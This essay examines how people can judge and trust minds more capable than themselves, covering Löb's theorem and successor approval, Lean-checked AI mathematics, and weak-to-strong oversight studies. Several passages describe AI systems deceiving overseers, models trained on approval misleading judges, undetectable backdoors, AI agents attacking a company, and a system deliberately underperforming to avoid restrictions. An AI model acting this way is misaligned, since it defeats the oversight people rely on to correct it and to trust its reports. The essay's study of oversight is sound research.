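Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and as of November 2026 about four years of his range remain. Machines now surpass people at many specific tasks, but people still choose which problems to work on and decide which results to trust.

Time horizons are little help in judging the later date. In May 2026, 56 months before the end of 2030, METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach about 4,000 hours by the end of 2030, or two years of full-time work. If it doubles every four months, as Anthropic thinks it now does, it will reach about 260,000 hours, more than a century of work. Even then, the measure would cover only tasks with clear instructions and a definite way to check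 the answer.

If Anthropic's pace stayed at double its 2024 and 2025 rate, the company would make roughly eight years of progress, measured at the earlier rate, before the end of 2030. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, a system that can advance the field under human supervision, by March 2028. If it succeeds on time, less than three years will remain before the end of 2030 to get from that system to a mind more intelligent than any human, whereas Chalmers allowed decades for a step of that kind.

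Intelligence amplification, the route Vinge preferred, is harder to date because it has no clear threshold, as his example of a scientist with a good workstation showed. Still, an engineer who directs a dozen AI agents is closer to what he had in mind than an awake computer is.

A deliberate slowdown could also push the date back. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed. Vinge thought competition would defeat any such attempt. Anthropic shares that worry, and says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did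 the same.

Vinge's later date is therefore still possible, unlike Good's, but it is far from certain. Vinge based it mainly on the growth of computer hardware, which has been enormous. But Anthropic admits that more computing power and data might not produce research judgment. If so, overcoming that limit would take a new idea, and nobody can predict when that will come by extrapolating from past growth.

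## Judging and trusting a mind more capable than oneself

If AI systems take over the design of their successors, someone or something still has to approve each new design before it runs. Under Vingean uncertainty, the approver may be fairly sure of what the new system will achieve but can't foresee its exact choices. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this limit to design, where a designer has to approve a more capable successor without knowing exactly what it will perceive, think or do.

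IBM's programmers had to judge a chess player better than themselves. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, points out that they ran Deep Blue without knowing in advance what moves it would make against Kasparov or how he would reply. They knew how it searched through possible continuations, which justified an abstract belief that it was trying to win and would reason effectively to that end. They could also play practice games first, and at worst a loss would have embarrassed IBM. A designer who can't safely test a successor, or can't switch it off afterwards, needs stronger grounds for trusting it.

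That argument has to be general, because nobody can list the successor's actions in advance and prove each one safe. The designer needs a statement such as "for every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then *b* is safe". Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this kind of reasoning in the technical report *Vingean Reflection*. According to MIRI's announcement, *New report* (2015), they wanted to ensure that an agent reasons reliably about its future versions. If the agent accepts only proofs, a theorem of logic soon limits this reasoning.

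### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory *T*, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, and acts only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It reasons as follows:

1. The successor takes an action *b* only if it has found a proof in *T* that *b* is safe.
2. So if the successor takes *b*, then *T* proves "*b* is safe".
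3. If *T* proves "*b* is safe", then *b* is safe.
4. So every action that the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish steps 1 and 2 by examining the successor's code. Step 3 looks just as harmless, since the agent already relies on *T* for everything it does. But the agent has to prove step 3 within *T*, without knowing which action *b* is. To trust its successor on every subject, it needs *T* to prove the following for every statement *φ*:

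if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a formal system *T* that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true" only for statements *φ* that it already proves. If *T* proved this for every *φ*, it would prove everything, including 0 = 1 and "*b* is safe", however deadly *b* is.

To see why, write □*φ* for "*T* proves *φ*", and suppose that *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*. A technique of Gödel's makes it possible to write a sentence *L* that is equivalent to □*L* → *φ*, or "if *T* proves *L*, then *φ*". The proof then runs:

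1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Checking a proof is mechanical, so *T* also proves □*L*.
2. *L* is equivalent to □*L* → *φ*. Combined with □*L*, this gives *φ*, so *T* proves *φ*.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only facts that *T* can itself prove, so *T* proves □*L* → □*φ*.
4. By assumption, *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*. So *T* proves □*L* → *φ*.
5. That is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*, and therefore also □*L*.
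6. From □*L* and □*L* → *φ*, *T* proves *φ*.

When *φ* is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to *T* proving its own consistency. Gödel's theorem about consistency, which Lem's Golem cites, is therefore a special case.

The obstacle applies only to trust given in advance. If the successor presents a proof that a specific action is safe, the agent can check each line and accept the conclusion without any general belief about *T*. But the agent would then have to review every action before the successor could take it, which loses most of the benefit of building a faster mind. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a less demanding requirement for programs that modify themselves, that each modification come with a proof. One can then prove that the whole system keeps a certain property. This works much better for properties that can be defined exactly, such as never deleting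 a certain file, than for "safe".

### Weaker successors and self-trust

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a way around the obstacle that uses a series of theories. *T*₀ is ordinary arithmetic, *T*₁ is *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ adds the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*₅ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₄. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because no theory in the series has to prove that its own theorems are true.

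The drawback is that every successor must use a weaker theory than its designer. An agent that starts with *T*₁₀₀ can have a line of at most a hundred successors, and the last of them can't approve a successor of its own. Starting with an infinite ordinal only delays the end. An agent at *T*_ω may give its successor any finite number, even a trillion, but each later successor must have a smaller number, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Alexander's theorem about idealised agents leads to the same descent, since an agent that knows another agent's code and knows that the other agent is truthful must outrank it.

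The lost theorems would probably matter little to an engineer, since few practical questions depend on the difference between *T*₁₀₀ and *T*₉₉. A more awkward problem is that the agent can't approve an exact copy of itself. It can't even justify leaving itself running until tomorrow, because tomorrow it will still be using the same theory.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces proof with probability. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises them as it computes longer. For example, it learns to give each possible value of a remote digit of π a probability of about one in ten until it has computed that digit.

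Garrabrant and colleagues define good probabilities using an imaginary market, in which the probability of a sentence is the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Traders may use any strategy whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. An algorithm for setting the prices meets the definition if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. Any pattern of mistakes that such a trader could exploit must therefore eventually disappear from the prices.

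One such mistake would be to distrust its own later opinions. If a more informed version of the algorithm was usually right when it gave a sentence a probability of 90 per cent, and the present version ignored this, a trader could profit from the difference. So the algorithm comes to trust its later self. If it assumes that its later self will give a sentence at least 90 per cent, it gives the sentence roughly 90 per cent or more today. This resembles the step that Löb's theorem forbids, but the theorem doesn't apply because the algorithm is only confident that its later self is right and has no proof of it.

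The result shows that a mind can have good grounds to trust a better-informed version of itself, but it doesn't provide a way to approve a new AI system. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. They also cover only the mathematical beliefs of one algorithm as it runs for longer, whereas a real successor may have a different design and different goals.

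### When checking is easier than finding

People rarely have proofs about AI systems, so they judge the systems mostly by their work. Judging work can be much easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper, but anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can check it in a minute.

Mathematicians can make a proof simple to check by writing it in Lean, a programming language in which a small program verifies every step. This program would never discover an interesting theorem, but it can reject an invalid proof by the best mathematician in the world.

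This method had a large trial on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. An unreleased model had produced the results after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI claimed full solutions to about 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

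OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says experts spotted the error.

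Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, about 42 per cent, had a Lean proof of their main result. Infobae still gave the same share in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the proofs without Lean versions.

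A result about the Riemann zeta function shows the method at its best. The function's zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out, and the Riemann hypothesis places all the important ones on the line where the real part is ½. The model's 199-page paper claims that no zero has a real part above ⅞. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the result's Lean statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function, and that someone has replicated the check. A mathematician who reads those nine lines carefully, and trusts Lean, has strong grounds to believe the theorem without following the paper.

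The claimed solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is much less secure. It states that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which were also unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which examined 38 of the 372 groups of manuscripts, lists the proof among the headline results that still needed independent checking. Human checking was slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

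### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) argues that progress reports usually run these two questions together, and presents a tool that separates them. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system translated research papers into Lean, and four experts who compared the results with the originals found 21 mismatches in work that Lean had accepted in full. One unacceptable kind of change was to assume the key facts of a proof instead of deriving them.

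The explanation in a paper may also differ from the proof that Lean checked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't match. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. They conclude that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper's argument is right, though they don't claim that the argument is wrong.

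They illustrate the problem with a school-level example. For *x* ≥ −1, the expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for that argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw that Lean accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound. So people who want to learn from a machine's written proofs, and not just know which theorems are true, still have to check the writing.

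A later dispute concerned the theorem itself. In October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that the equations of Yang–Mills theory, which underlie particle physics, define a mathematically consistent theory. The physicists in charge of releasing the proof later published the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. Experts can settle whether he is right by comparing the theorem stated in the code with the official description, without understanding the proof.

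Lean also cannot check whether an idea is new. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for each result. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Most questions people ask AI systems have no automatic checker like Lean, so researchers have tested how well weaker judges do without one. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels produced by weaker models, including the mistaken labels. They measured how much of the performance gap between the weak and strong models this closed, the same score that Anthropic's agents later tried to raise. If the weak model gets 60 per cent right and the strong model would get 90 per cent after training on correct labels, a strong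 model that gets 84 per cent after training on the weak model's labels has closed four-fifths of the gap.

When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, ordinary training closed about a quarter of the gap. A method that encouraged the strong model to stay confident when it disagreed with its supervisor closed nearly 80 per cent. But in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train their products, ordinary training seldom closed more than a fifth.

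The strong models could outperform their teachers because they had already learned much of what they needed from human text, and the labels only had to indicate the task. But a superhuman mind's most important knowledge might not appear in any human text.

Another approach is to have two strong systems debate each other before a judge. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could quote passages that a program had checked against the text. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48 to 76 per cent and that of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, probably because a true answer is easier to defend than a false one when quotations can expose a lie.

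In this experiment, though, the judges lacked only the text, and could have answered the questions themselves if they had read it. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge saw everything but reasoned less well than the debaters. Debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play games in which one tries to deceive and another tries to catch it, then used Elo ratings to estimate how often chains of increasingly strong overseers would succeed. When the overseen system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, the estimated success rates were as follows.

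| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 per cent |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5 per cent |
| Finding a backdoor in computer code | 10.0 per cent |
| War game | 9.4 per cent |

The last two are close to the 9 per cent a chess player would expect to score against someone rated 400 points higher. These games are simple, and other rules would change the numbers, but oversight worked at least half the time only in debate.

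Training a system to satisfy a judge can make the judge's approval a worse measure of whether an answer is right. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in work presented in 2025, trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge their answers. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

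OSVerify, a refereeing program that runs on leading AI models, has produced encouraging results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that it found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central mathematical problems. OpenAI's own reviewers had missed the mistakes, experts confirmed them, and the main conclusions survived correction. The referee was probably no better at mathematics than the system that wrote the preprints. If so, spotting an error took less ability than producing the result.

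The same source gives a reason to distrust a clean review. After OSVerify found a major error in another AI-assisted proof, GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. If each of three reviewers independently misses 40 per cent of errors, an error has about a 6 per cent chance of getting past them all. If they all miss the same errors, the chance is still 40 per cent.

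A judge can also reject work merely because the judge can't follow it. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile October results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". That answer is evidence of an error only if the model can identify one.

### Claims that a weaker mind can check

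These cases suggest that what matters most is the kind of claim, more than how far above the judge its source is.

| Claim | What a weaker judge can do | What the judge still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| This theorem is true | Read the formal statement and run Lean | The definitions and the checker |
| This conjecture is false | Work through a counterexample | Very little, if the example is small |
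| This program does what we want | Run it on many inputs | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
| This drug helps patients | Run a trial | That no rare or late effects exist |
| This program has no backdoor | Search for one | That the search missed nothing |
| This is the best plan | Compare it with known plans | That no unknown plan is better |

Claims that something exists are usually the easiest to check, because one example settles them. Claims that something doesn't exist, such as a flaw or a dangerous side effect, need either a proof or a complete search. If a program handles a million random inputs correctly, a tester can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than three in a million. But the test doesn't rule out a failure on an input that the program's designer chose as a secret trigger. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions,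 that someone who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing from outside would reveal.

Debate has a similar weakness. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can build a long argument in which some step must be wrong but nobody can find which, so the honest debater has no specific error to point to. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which one side must state how probable each step is. They proved that it lets an honest debater win efficiently, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those probabilities.

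Claims are hardest to check when the judge's own approval is the only test. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* counts human psychology among the domains whose rules people don't fully know. An adviser that understood those rules better than its client could make a bad plan sound convincing in ways the client had never learned to notice.

### Telling two stronger minds apart

A judge can often rank two minds more capable than itself by giving them tasks whose results it can check. People in the fictional universe of Orion's Arm have to take the ratings of higher minds on faith, but mathematicians could give two AI systems the same 4,000 open problems, write the formal statements themselves, and count how many each system proves in Lean. If one system solved 372 and the other solved 800, including nearly all of those 372, the second would clearly be better at these problems, even if nobody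 understood any of the proofs.

A judge can even detect an ability that it lacks. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A friend who can't see a difference will be right half the time, and has less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. If this friend passes the test and a second friend fails, she can conclude that the second is worse at seeing the difference or is pretending to be.

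When the judge has to rely on its own opinion, it matters whether its errors are random. If it prefers the better of two answers only 55 per cent of the time but its errors are independent, its majority verdict after about 270 comparisons will be right 95 per cent of the time. But if it consistently prefers longer or more confident answers, more comparisons will make it surer of the wrong conclusion.

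Tests can also be too easy to measure the most capable systems, as METR's were with Claude Mythos Preview. Open problems are less limited in this way because there are so many of them, but people still have to be able to state them. Any mind can also perform below its ability. A very capable system that expected a high score to bring tighter restrictions could solve only as many problems as a weaker rival, and the score wouldn't show which was more capable. Once people have ruled out cheating and luck, a result therefore gives only a lower bound on what a mind can do.
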